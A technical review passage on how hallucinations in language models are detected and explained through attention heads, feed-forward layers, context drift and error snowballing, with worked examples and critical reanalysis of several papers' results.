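ReDeEP detects hallucinations in answers that a model generates after being given a correct and relevant document. Sun and colleagues assume that such an answer draws on both the document, through attention heads, and what the model learned in training, through feed-forward layers. They score the use of each source separately.

The external-context score measures whether the output resembles what a head attended to. For each head, they take the 10% of document tokens with the highest attention weights and average these tokens' last-layer hidden states to get a vector $e$. The score is the cosine similarity between $e$ and the last-layer state of the newest token, $x_n$:

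$$E = \frac{e \cdot x_n}{\|e\|\,\|x_n\|}$$

It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

The parametric-knowledge score measures how far a feed-forward layer shifts the predicted distribution. They apply the logit lens to the residual stream just before and just after the layer, which gives two probability distributions, $q$ and $q'$. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

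$$P = H\!\left(\frac{q + q'}{2}\right) - \frac{H(q) + H(q')}{2}$$

$H$ is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. With natural logarithms, the score is 0 if the layer changes nothing and about 0.69 if the two distributions do not overlap.

Consider an invented document of 20 tokens that gives a museum's opening time as ten. The model has written "The museum opens at" and has to choose between "ten" and "nine". A head's two most attended document tokens have last-layer states of (3, 1) and (1, 3), so $e$ is (2, 2). The scores might then look like this for a faithful and a hallucinated answer:

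| | Model writes "ten" | Model writes "nine" |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer state $x_n$ | (3, 2) | (3, −2) |
| External-context score $E$ | 10/√104 = 0.981 | 2/√104 = 0.196 |
| Probabilities of "ten" and "nine" before the layer | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Probabilities after the layer | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Parametric-knowledge score $P$ | 0.007 | 0.193 |
| $P - E$ | −0.974 | −0.003 |

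ReDeEP's detector sums $P$ over selected feed-forward layers and subtracts the sum of $E$ over selected heads, using weights fitted by regression. It then averages the result over the response. A higher value means a greater risk of hallucination, as in the right-hand column.

The example also shows a weakness in the parametric-knowledge score, because the divergence measures the size of a shift but not its direction. A layer that corrected the answer to "ten" by moving the probabilities from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.8 and 0.2 would get the same 0.193. Similarly, the external-context score can be high for a false claim that stays on the document's topic.

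Sun and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-2-7B's responses in RAGTruth. In 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, the average external-context score was higher for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones. These results are not independent, because every head's score uses the same output vector. The difference tended to be larger in heads with higher copying scores (correlation 0.41). In the later feed-forward layers, the parametric-knowledge score was higher for hallucinated responses, which agrees with Jiang and colleagues' finding that late feed-forward layers can displace a correct answer.

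The causal evidence is weaker. Sun and colleagues replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, in a separate test, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes made truthful responses less probable, and by more than the same changes to nearby components did. The model therefore depends on these parts to write faithful text. But a tenfold increase is far outside the normal range, and the tests don't show that the same parts cause the hallucinations that occur without intervention.

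ReDeEP detected hallucinations on RAGTruth with an AUROC of 0.73 using Llama-2-7B. A version that compares chunks of text using a separate embedding model reached 0.75, while the best competing method reached 0.73. Other groups' re-runs and a later reanalysis of the benchmark score were less favourable.

Sun and colleagues also examined why the external-context score is low in hallucinated responses. They divided each document into passages, found the one that received the most attention during the false part of the response, and asked GPT-4o whether it was relevant to the error. GPT-4o judged it relevant in 77.5% of cases. They conclude that the heads usually attend to the right passage and that the model loses the information afterwards, perhaps because other heads suppress it. They don't report how often GPT-4o would judge a randomly chosen passage relevant, so the true share could be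 lower.

### Attention to the document and to the first token

A simpler approach ignores content and measures only how much attention goes to the document. In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) computed the ratio between each head's attention to the context and its attention to the model's newly generated text, then trained a small classifier on these ratios. The classifier transferred from a 7-billion-parameter model to a 13-billion-parameter one without retraining. Using it to choose between possible continuations reduced hallucinations by 9.6% on XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries. *AggTruth* (2025) built its detection features from attention to the supplied passage alone.

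Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, also consider how tokens connect to each other. Their method, TOHA, treats each token as a point and sets the distance between two tokens to one minus the attention weight between them. It sets the distance between any two prompt tokens to zero. TOHA then finds the shortest set of links that connects every response token to the prompt, either directly or through other response tokens, and divides the links' total length by the number of response tokens.

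For example, a response might have two tokens. The first gives a weight of 0.7 to a word in the prompt, so its link has a length of 0.3. The second gives only 0.2 to the prompt but 0.6 to the first response token, so its shortest link is to that token, with a length of 0.4. The score is the total length, 0.7, divided by the number of response tokens, 2, which is 0.35. If no weight were above 0.1, the score would be at least 0.9.

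TOHA averages this score over at most ten heads, which it selects using about 100 labelled examples. With Mistral-7B, its AUROC was 0.96 on the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD but only 0.60 on news summaries. Many of the selected heads are also among the model's 25 strongest copying heads, so Bazarova and colleagues tried a version that uses only the four strongest copying heads and needs no labelled examples. On questions from CoQA, a set of conversations about short texts, this version's AUROC was 0.89 with Llama-2-7B, almost the same as the full method's 0.90. With Mistral-7B, it was 0.77, compared with 0.89 for the full method.

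In the heads that TOHA selects, tokens in hallucinated responses often attend strongly to the first token of the input, more so than tokens in grounded responses. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern when models failed to find the needle. The first token is typically a start-of-text marker, with no content to copy.

Softmax gives every head weights that add up to one, so a head must always attend to something. Many copying heads attend to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current pattern. Suppose a document mentions a rainy season without giving its dates, and the model has just written "a rainy season (". No date follows these words earlier in the text, but the head's weight still has to go to some token. In training, heads learn to put it on the first token, since every later token can attend to it. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

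Strong attention to the sink therefore suggests that a copying head has found nothing to copy. This is a warning sign when the model is about to write a date, but harmless before a word like "however". Attention to the sink also doesn't fully explain TOHA's scores. If the first token counts as part of the prompt, strong attention to it creates a short link, which should lower the score, yet hallucinated responses score higher. Perhaps grounded responses have even stronger links to the words they copy.

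The sink may also explain why two findings appear to conflict. Sun and colleagues found that attention mostly reaches the right passage in hallucinated responses, while Wu and colleagues found it on the first token. Sun and colleagues compared only passages of the document with each other, so a head could put 90% of its weight on the first token and still count as reaching the right passage, as long as that passage got more of the remaining 10% than any other passage did.

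### Smooth and jagged attention

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contextual Hallucinations in Large Language Models with Frequency-Aware Attention*, propose that the shape of attention matters as well as its amount. At one decoding step, they line up a head's weights in the order of the tokens and treat them as a signal, like a sound recording. A filter removes the slow changes and leaves a vector $z$ of rapid ones, whose length is the high-frequency energy:

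$$\rho = \|z\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j z_j^2}$$

The fluctuation is across positions in the text at a single step, not over time. One of their filters is the second difference, which subtracts twice each weight from the sum of its two neighbours. It is zero wherever the weights are equal or change at a steady rate. In their example, Llama-2-7B correctly writes that South America has a rainy season, then adds "December to March", which the document doesn't mention. The weights over the document have sharper peaks and more abrupt changes at "December" than at "rainy".

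They compute this energy for every head, separately for the document and for the text generated so far. They then train a linear classifier to label each token. They also re-ran earlier methods on the same data. The table gives the average AUROC over three RAGTruth tasks and HalluRAG, another dataset of answers based on documents.

| Method | Llama 7B | Llama 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.564 | 0.611 | 0.633 |
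| Spread of attention (entropy) | 0.763 | 0.788 | 0.830 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.848 |
| High-frequency energy (Fourier filter) | 0.805 | 0.820 | 0.853 |

The new method scores less than two points higher than Lookback Lens and uses two features per head instead of one. ReDeEP does much worse here than in its own paper, but Sun and colleagues designed it to score whole responses, not single tokens.

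Jagged attention can't be a sign of hallucination in every head. A retrieval head that puts all its attention on one correct word produces a spike, with second differences of 1, −2 and 1, while a head that spreads its attention evenly produces second differences of zero. The classifier can give each head's energy a positive or a negative weight, so it can detect hallucinations well even if attention in some heads doesn't become more jagged when the model hallucinates.

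There is similar evidence that models answering questions about images can attend strongly to an image and still be wrong about it. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) compares what different layers would answer. The layer with the most attention to the image gave the right answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 43% for the layer with the least high-frequency energy.

### Contradicting a document and lacking a fact

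If attention signals mostly reflect copying, they should be more useful for contextual hallucinations than for factual ones. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) tested this on six models in *The Map of Misbelief*. They call contextual hallucinations intrinsic and factual ones extrinsic. They tested for intrinsic hallucinations with passages that contradict themselves or known facts, or that don't contain the answer. They tested for extrinsic ones with questions based on Wikipedia and questions about invented entities.

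Their detector builds on RAUQ, a method by Vazhentsev and colleagues that combines the model's probability for each token, $p_t$, with confidence carried over from the previous token:

$$c_t = \alpha p_t + (1 - \alpha)\, a_t\, c_{t-1}$$

In the original method, $a_t$ is the attention from one selected head per layer to the previous token, because Vazhentsev and colleagues had noticed that this attention drops before errors. Hajji and colleagues also tried the average attention to all input tokens.

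Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, was the best detector for extrinsic errors because a model that lacks a fact tends to guess differently each time. It did poorly on intrinsic errors because the model often repeated the same wrong answer. On self-contradictory passages with Qwen-2.5-7B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.47, compared with 0.71 for the original RAUQ and 0.72 for the version with input tokens.

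Hajji and colleagues attribute the result for intrinsic errors to how much the model attends to the input. But a version that averages attention over all earlier tokens, including those the model generated, also reached 0.72. Since a head's weights add up to one, that average depends almost entirely on the length of the text, not on where the head attends. The study therefore supports using different detectors for the two kinds of error, but it doesn't establish that each kind has its own attention pattern. Hajji and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ to maximise AUROC on the same benchmarks, which probably inflates their method's scores.

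### What an attention weight leaves out

Many of these methods treat an attention weight as a measure of how much a token influenced the output. This can mislead because token $j$ contributes the vector $a_{ij} x_j W_{OV}$, whose length depends on the transformed state $x_j W_{OV}$ as well as on the weight $a_{ij}$. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and a word in the document a weight of 0.1. If their transformed states have lengths of 0.1 and 4, the first token adds a vector of length 0.09 to the residual stream, and the word adds one of length 0.4, which is more than four times as long.

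This length is the measure that follows most directly, and Kobayashi and colleagues proposed it in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). *TPA* (2025) describes a detector called NoVo that similarly uses the lengths of vectors from particular heads to indicate truthfulness. But length does not capture direction, so a head that copies "rainy" and one that suppresses it could write equally long vectors.

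Depth causes a further problem. By the middle layers, the hidden state at "season" also contains information from the words before it, so attention to that token is no longer attention to that word alone. Hajji and colleagues cite Abnar and Zuidema's finding from 2020 that raw weights in deeper layers often become nearly uniform and agree poorly with other measures of importance. Abnar and Zuidema's remedy, attention rollout, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much of each input token reaches the current one. In the formula, $A^{(l)}$ is layer $l$'s attention matrix averaged over heads, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the part of the hidden state that passes through unchanged:

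$$R^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{(l)} + I\right) R^{(l-1)}$$

Rollout accounts for how tokens mix but ignores the output-value matrices and the feed-forward layers. In Hajji and colleagues' tests, it was hardly better than a plain average over heads. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, both had an AUROC of 0.80.

Attention weights are still useful for detection because a classifier only needs them to differ between true and false statements, and Lookback Lens shows that they do. That difference isn't enough to explain an error. Masking a head gives better evidence of the cause because it removes the head's entire output.

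*CORTEX* (2026) avoids the problem differently, by measuring how each answer token's internal representation changes when the model gets the reference documents. This captures the documents' influence whichever heads carry it. The method also uses attention patterns to trace influence that arrives through earlier parts of the answer. If a model has already copied "rainy season" from a document, it can repeat the phrase later by attending to its own earlier text. A detector that considers only attention to the document could then flag the repetition as a hallucination.

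## Drift as misleading context accumulates

A model can also go wrong because its prompt contains text that is mistaken or irrelevant to the question. In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) added such text to questions one piece at a time and recorded how far the models' hidden states and attention patterns moved from where they started. They report that drift and hallucination grow together until the attention pattern "locks", after which corrections stop working. Their published tables give good reasons to doubt this result, which would be important if it held.

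### Fifteen rounds of added context

The questions come from TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions on 38 topics. For each question, GPT-4o wrote two sets of snippets, and people then checked and edited them. One set, the relevant track, adds statements about the question's subject, some of them flawed, without giving the full answer. The other, the irrelevant track, adds statements about something else. The abstract describes these irrelevant snippets as deliberately misleading, but the description of the method calls them factual and unrelated, so errors in this track may come from distraction rather than deception.

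Wei and colleagues tested two models each from the Qwen2.5, Falcon3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They first ran each model without added context, then added more context to the prompt in each of 15 rounds. Three detectors checked each answer, and it counted as a hallucination if any of them flagged it. This rule misses few hallucinations but produces many false alarms. If each detector wrongly flagged 20% of true answers, independently of the others, the combined rule would flag 49% of them.

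Four measures compare round $r$ with the baseline. Cosine drift uses the hidden states $h_0$ and $h_r$, and is 0 if they point in the same direction:

$$D_{\cos} = 1 - \frac{h_0 \cdot h_r}{\|h_0\|\,\|h_r\|}$$

The other three use the attention distributions $a_0$ and $a_r$. Entropy drift is the increase in how widely attention spreads:

$$D_{\text{ent}} = H(a_r) - H(a_0), \qquad H(a) = -\sum_i a_i \ln a_i$$

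Jensen–Shannon drift is the same divergence that ReDeEP applies to predicted words, here applied to attention:

$$D_{\text{JS}} = H\!\left(\frac{a_0 + a_r}{2}\right) - \frac{H(a_0) + H(a_r)}{2}$$

Spearman drift ranks the $n$ positions by attention in each distribution and compares the two rankings, where $d_i$ is the difference between position $i$'s two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

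Despite its name, this last measure is a correlation. It is 1 if the positions stay in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| | Relevant, round 1 | Round 7 | Round 15 | Irrelevant, round 1 | Round 7 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cosine drift | 0.158 | 0.237 | 0.228 | 0.286 | 0.270 | 0.273 |
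| Entropy drift | 0.875 | 1.713 | 2.032 | 0.943 | 1.434 | 1.645 |
| Jensen–Shannon drift | 0.6748 | 0.6897 | 0.6913 | 0.6786 | 0.6903 | 0.6916 |
| Spearman drift | −0.0934 | −0.0167 | −0.0078 | −0.0764 | −0.0128 | −0.0061 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that drift grows and then levels off after five to seven rounds. They think relevant context leads the model to make confident, self-consistent errors, while irrelevant context leads it off topic. Their boldest claim is that once Jensen–Shannon drift reaches about 0.69 and Spearman drift approaches zero, the model has crossed an "attention-locking" threshold and its hallucinations resist correction.

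### Why attention drift stops at 0.69

As in ReDeEP, this divergence can't exceed $\ln 2$ (about 0.693), its value for two distributions that don't overlap. A value that climbs to 0.69 and stays there has nearly reached this maximum, so the levelling off need not reflect any change in the model.

Length alone can push the measure close to this limit. The baseline prompt is shorter than the later ones, so Wei and colleagues pad its attention vector with zeros until the two vectors have equal length. Suppose a model spreads its attention evenly over every prompt it gets. Over a 20-token question, each token has a weight of 0.05. Over a 400-token prompt, each has a weight of 0.0025, and 380 of those tokens face a zero in the baseline. If $q$ is the short length divided by the long one, the divergence is

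$$D_{\text{JS}} = \ln 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1+q)\ln(1+q) - q \ln q\right]$$

This gives 0.593 for 20 tokens against 400, and 0.665 for 20 against 2,000. The model in this example treats all text identically, so nothing in it could lock.

The published drift values look much more like a product of prompt length than a property of the models. At round 15, all six models have a Jensen–Shannon drift of 0.6912 or 0.6913 in the relevant track and exactly 0.6916 in the irrelevant one. The Spearman values are stronger evidence because they are identical to four decimals for the two Qwen models in every published round of both tracks, as they are for the two Llama models. The two Falcon models never differ by more than 0.0001. Models in one family have different weights but split text into tokens in the same way, so a given prompt has the same length for both. Spearman drift is also almost exactly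 inversely proportional to the number of rounds. For the Qwen models in the relevant track, multiplying it by the round number gives between −0.114 and −0.118 in every published round from the fifth on.

There may be another problem, because the divergence is too large after a single round. It is already at least 0.6737 for every model, above even the 2,000-token example, which means that the two distributions have less than 3% of their weight in common. Yet many heads put a large share of their weight on the first token of the input, whatever follows. If both distributions gave that token half of their weight, the divergence couldn't exceed 0.35. Unless Wei and colleagues left the first token out, their comparison probably doesn't match up the same tokens. This could happen, for example, if their code flattened whole tables of attention weights, of different widths, into long vectors before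 comparing them. This is an inference from the numbers, and confirming it would require checking the code.

The claim about correction is also poorly supported. Wei and colleagues report a correlation of −0.66 between the convergence of the attention measures and how correctable the hallucinations are. But the experiment they describe has one phase for counting hallucinations and another for recording internal states, and neither includes an attempt to correct an answer.

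Drift can level off for other reasons. *Drift No More?* (2025) studied multi-turn conversations and found that drift settled at a finite level. On τ-bench, where a simulated user talks to an AI agent, Llama 3.1 8B had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.213, far below the limit, so the limit can't explain that plateau. Reminding the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the drift. The study measured drift away from a goal, not towards a false statement, so it doesn't refute locking, but it shows that a plateau alone doesn't mean a model is beyond correction.

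### Hidden states that move back

Cosine drift doesn't depend on prompt length in the same mechanical way, because a hidden state has the same number of coordinates however long the text is. It also doesn't follow the pattern Wei and colleagues describe. In the relevant track, Llama3-8B's value rises from 0.1925 in round 1 to 0.2394 in round 3, then falls to 0.2116 by round 15. Across the six models and two tracks, cosine drift is lower at round 15 than at round 1 in six of the twelve cases. The sharpest fall is in Qwen2.5-1.5B's irrelevant track, from 0.1390 to 0.0666. By this measure, the model's state moves back towards its baseline while its reported hallucination rate rises from 0.90 to 1.00.

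The comparison between tracks is also shaky. Wei and colleagues say that relevant context generally moves hidden states further, and take this as evidence of deeper absorption. But in Qwen2.5-7B, irrelevant context moves them further in every published round. They also describe a trade-off across the six models, with entropy drift growing faster in models where the tracks differ less (a correlation of −0.71, with $p < 0.01$). If each model contributed one data point, that correlation would have a $p$ value of about 0.11.

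Entropy drift rises in every model and both tracks, but it doesn't level off. In Qwen2.5-7B's relevant track, it is still rising between rounds 7 and 15. A longer prompt would produce this too, since attention spread evenly over $n$ tokens has an entropy of $\ln n$.

### The text behind the hallucination rates

The hallucination rates already range from 0.78 to 0.96 in round 1, so they have little room to rise. The table has no baseline row showing how often the models were wrong without added context. In the irrelevant track, every model reaches 1.00 by round 5. In the relevant track, Llama3-8B starts and ends at 0.90, although the paper's text reports that it reached about 0.94.

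All 84 published rates are multiples of 0.02, as they would be if Wei and colleagues had computed them from 50 questions rather than all 817. With 50 questions, a rate near 0.9 would have a standard error of about four percentage points, and Qwen2.5-7B's rise from 0.86 to 0.92 would be a difference of three answers.

The same table gives BERTScore, which measures how similar a text's word vectors are to those of a reference answer. All six models score 0.8119 in the irrelevant track in every published round from the seventh on, and 0.8228 in the relevant track from the ninth on. Six models writing their own answers are very unlikely to produce the same average to four decimals in round after round.

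The likely explanation is that BERTScore cuts off long text. With its standard English model, it drops anything beyond 510 tokens, according to its documentation page, PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*. If Wei and colleagues scored the whole text, including the prompt, with the snippets at the start, the snippets would fill all 510 tokens after a few rounds. The scored text would then be the same for every model and every later round, and it would contain none of the answer.

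The ROUGE-L scores support the same conclusion. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that a text shares, in order, with the reference, adjusted for length. For Qwen2.5-7B in the relevant track, it falls from 0.0396 in round 5 to 0.0156 in round 15. The score drops by a factor of 2.5 as the number of rounds triples, which is roughly what would happen if the scored text grew by one snippet per round.

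This is an inference, because the tables don't state what text each detector received. But if the hallucination detectors received the same text, a rate of 1.00 in the irrelevant track would only mean that unrelated snippets don't match the reference answer. The table also has simpler mistakes. In rounds 7 and 15, all ten numbers in Llama3-8B's row are identical to those in Qwen2.5-1.5B's. The other models' rows differ slightly in those rounds, so someone probably copied the wrong rows.

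Another study also gives reason to doubt that a few unrelated snippets make hallucination nearly certain. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) put shuffled book passages before questions on science and technical subjects. Most models' accuracy stayed almost flat as the passages got longer. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by about 10%, but its results varied too much between runs to support a firm conclusion.

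### Separating drift from length

Even with perfect measurements, this design couldn't show that drift causes false answers. Every round adds text, so any two quantities that grow with the amount of text will correlate, as the hallucination rate would with the number of commas in the prompt.

A better experiment would add a third track of neutral text with the same number of tokens in each round. Drift that appears equally in this track is due to length, and only drift beyond that amount could be due to misleading content. The experiment would also compare questions within a round. At round 7, every prompt has had the same number of additions, so if drift matters, it should be larger on questions the model gets wrong than on those it gets right. This comparison isn't possible in the irrelevant track, because by round 5 it has no answers labelled correct.

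Neither step would rule out a common cause, such as a hard question that both shifts the hidden state and produces an error. To test for one, researchers would have to leave the misleading text in the prompt, restore the hidden state to its baseline value, and see whether the right answer returns.

### Neutral and conflicting text at the same length

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, ran the neutral-text comparison on a simple retrieval task. The prompt contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends by asking for the river's code. The surrounding text is either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or made up of more sentences of the same form about randomly chosen nouns. The prompt length and the position of the key sentence stay the same.

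Neutral text barely reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored between 0.96 and 1.00 at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Three other small models did about as well up to 4,000 tokens, while OLMo-2-1B fell to 0.91 at 2,048. When similar sentences filled the same space, accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to between 0.11 and 0.21.

Nearly all of the damage in shorter prompts came from sentences that gave the river a different code. Sentences about other nouns made very little difference. Liu measures the loss as the natural logarithm of the factor by which the right code's probability falls. In Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, the average loss was 0.03 without a conflicting code, 1.37 with one and 2.24 with two. A loss of 1.37 means the probability fell to about a quarter of its original value.

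This may not be a failure of the model, though. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another as 7310, nothing in the prompt marks the first as correct, so a careful human reader would have to guess too. A model that split its probability evenly between the two codes would have a loss of 0.69, while one that confidently picked a code at random would have a much higher average loss. Liu's results on conflict are therefore better evidence about contradictory prompts than about weak retrieval. The result for neutral text doesn't have this problem and is more useful here because it shows that a prompt can grow enormously without making the model's answers wrong.

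Softmax helps to explain the difference. A rival sentence with the same attention score as the right one gets the same weight. A thousand neutral tokens, each scoring 10 lower, together get about 4.5% as much weight as the right sentence, because $1000 \times e^{-10} \approx 0.045$.

Liu tested this by measuring how much attention the key sentence kept in the eight heads that attended to it most in a short prompt. Over 126,473 trials, the logarithm of that attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss within each model, compared with 2% to 8% for the logarithm of length. Attention to a specific, relevant sentence is a far better predictor than the length-driven quantities in Wei and colleagues' tables. In prompts without a conflict, however, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation, so much of its predictive power comes from the difference between prompts with and without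 a conflict. Liu didn't change the attention and says the evidence is not causal.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, reached the opposite conclusion on harder tasks. They put a long stretch of text between a problem's description and the question. With 30,000 tokens in between, Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, without error, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the added text was only whitespace, and when the researchers masked it so that the model couldn't attend to it. They tested recitation in a separate run, so the model may have retrieved the problem less accurately while solving it.

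Liu repeated the masking experiment and found a flaw in using it to test the effect of length. The model can't attend to masked tokens, but they still take up positions, which leaves a gap of thousands of positions unlike anything in its training. In the retrieval task, 32,000 tokens of numbers lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 percentage points when masked, but didn't lower it when visible. Whitespace also has an effect of its own. On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% without filler. At 4,096 tokens, it scored 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with that text masked and 36.0% with whitespace.

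These results leave open whether length alone harms reasoning. Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, and the models in the retrieval task have at most 3 billion parameters. The evidence that length alone is harmless is much stronger for finding a stated fact than for reasoning.

### Restoring the state that irrelevant text disturbed

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) carried out the missing intervention for irrelevant text. In their running example, the model completes "The capital of Germany is". Adding a sentence about computers performing mathematical simulations lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 2.3. Adding a sentence that names Munich as the capital lowers it by 2.6, only slightly more. Liu's conflict explanation doesn't apply to the sentence about computers, because that sentence offers no rival answer.

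Enrichment at "Germany" stayed effectively unchanged, so the model hadn't lost what it had stored about the country. Kukreja and colleagues then looked for attention heads that attended to the irrelevant text while giving less support to the right answer. These "intrusion heads" wrote words related to the distracting text into the last token's state, but "Berlin" lost support mainly because the heads contributed less from the question. Each head has a fixed total of attention weight, so any weight on the sentence about computers leaves less for the rest of the prompt.

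In their broadest test, they ran each prompt with and without the irrelevant text. At every decoding step of the run with the irrelevant text, they replaced the last token's hidden state at one layer with the state from the clean run. On average, this recovered 97.6% of the accuracy that the models had lost across four tasks, two in arithmetic and two in answering questions from documents. However, the model computes its next token from that state, so if the clean state already contains most of the answer, the patch simply supplies it. The result shows that the damage passes through the last token's state, which is nearly unavoidable in a transformer, but it reveals little about how the damage arises.

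A second intervention doesn't borrow anything from a clean run. Kukreja and colleagues stopped about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the context from the last token. If $P$ is what a head writes from the context, $U$ is what it writes from everything else and $a$ is its total weight on the context, the head's output changes by

$$-P + \frac{a}{1-a}\,U$$

If a head had put 40% of its weight on the context, the mask would remove that contribution and increase the rest of the head's output by two thirds. The researchers chose the heads using simple factual prompts and kept the same ones for the other tasks. The mask recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average (range 48.5% to 63.3%). Applying it to a larger set of 20 heads, some of which also attended to useful evidence, recovered only 30.5%.

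This is reasonable causal evidence that irrelevant text does harm partly by drawing a few heads away from the question, which is a more specific claim than that drift as a whole leads to error. A change in internal state can also be useful. When Kukreja and colleagues restored the clean outputs of a whole block of middle-layer heads, they recovered 41% to 90% of the logit the right answer had lost to a misleading sentence, but the same replacement removed 45% to 87% of the benefit from a sentence that stated the correct answer. Both sentences had moved the state away from its baseline, so we can't use distance from the baseline to distinguish a misled model from a well-informed one.

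## How an error starts and spreads from token to token

Misleading text in the context can come from the model as well as the user, because a model takes its own output as input. After it writes a false statement, attention heads can read the false words at each later decoding step, and copying heads can repeat them.

### From one wrong token to a false paragraph

Suppose a model is writing about a chemist who was born in Vienna. After "She was born in", it gives "Vienna" a probability of 0.7 and "Prague" 0.3, and sampling happens to pick "Prague". Nothing in the text marks this word as a 30% guess. The next three sentences name the river in her home town, her university and the language she spoke at school. With "Prague" in the text, the model gives the Vltava a probability of 0.95, Charles University 0.9 and Czech 0.95. The probability of the whole false paragraph is

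$$0.3 \times 0.95 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \approx 0.24$$

Only the first step was a gamble. Each later detail is false about the chemist but very likely given the words before it.

If the model instead had an independent 30% chance of getting each of the four details wrong, all four would be wrong in only 0.8% of texts. The average number of false details would be 1.2, close to the 1.14 in the Prague example (which assumes the model makes no mistakes after "Vienna"). So one error leading to others doesn't necessarily make a model wrong more often on average, but it concentrates the errors in fewer texts. To detect this effect, researchers have to look at how errors cluster, and clusters can have other causes.

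*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes the effect to associations learned in training. Words already in the context make an associated but false continuation more likely. For example, a mention of "Lion King" raises the probability of "Elton John".

### Committing to an answer too early

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave this pattern its usual name, snowballing. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions that a transformer can't reliably answer in one step. The sets asked whether a number was prime (always yes), whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college (always no), and whether a list of twelve flights connected two cities (always no). GPT-4's first token was "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT's was 98.40%, so both models nearly always answered before writing out any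 reasoning. GPT-4 got 16.6% of the questions right, and ChatGPT got 39.87%.

The models then generated justifications for their wrong answers. GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. Once a model has answered that a prime number is not prime, any factorisation it gives to support that answer must be false. But when the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 answered no. When checked in separate sessions, GPT-4 identified 87% of its false claims as false, and ChatGPT identified 67%.

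So a missing fact can't explain most of these claims. The exact percentages are less certain, because the right answer to a question about a false claim is always no, so a general tendency to say no would raise the percentages.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to think step by step before answering. Errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. This fits the idea that committing to an answer early causes the errors, but the extra steps also give the model more computation, which could explain the improvement too. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors still included a false claim that the model could recognise as false when shown it separately.

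### Models that can correct themselves

Newer models often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and they can notice a mistake on the way. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. He then measured how often the model still reached the right answer, and defined the blind spot as

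$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's text}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's text}}$$

In one example, a model was asked what 1 + 1 is, and its reply already contained "The answer is 3". It ended its turn without correcting the error, although it corrected the same claim when it came from the user. This blind spot for errors in a model's own output averaged 64.5% across 14 open models with no reasoning mode in use.

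Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer in 11.7% of cases without "Wait" and 86.8% with it. Turning reasoning on instead gave 84.3%. Part of the blind spot may therefore come from models stopping as soon as their reply looks complete. Tsui also attributes it to training data, because phrases such as "Wait" or "Hold on" are almost absent from typical examples used to train non-reasoning models but common in the data from reasoning models.

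Reasoning models had a small or even negative blind spot, which means that they handle their own errors about as well as a user's, though they may handle both badly. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, had a blind spot of 0.5% on one set of difficult mathematics problems, yet it failed on about half of them in both conditions. This helps reconcile Tsui's result with *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), which found that reasoning models could identify unhelpful thoughts when asked but struggled to recover when researchers inserted the same thoughts into their reasoning.

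Inserted errors also differ from errors that a model makes itself. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Zhang and colleagues found far higher rates, probably in part because they asked a narrow question about one isolated claim, which is easier than finding the mistake in a longer solution.

*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) examines errors that arose naturally in the reasoning of two small Qwen3 models, one of them trained to reason at length. A much larger model located the false step and rewrote it as a separate question. In nearly 70% of the hallucinated cases, the small model answered that question correctly. Hu and colleagues conclude that the earlier reasoning had misled it. But a model that gets a fact right only some of the time could also succeed on a second attempt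 by luck. A fairer comparison would also regenerate the step with the earlier reasoning left in place.

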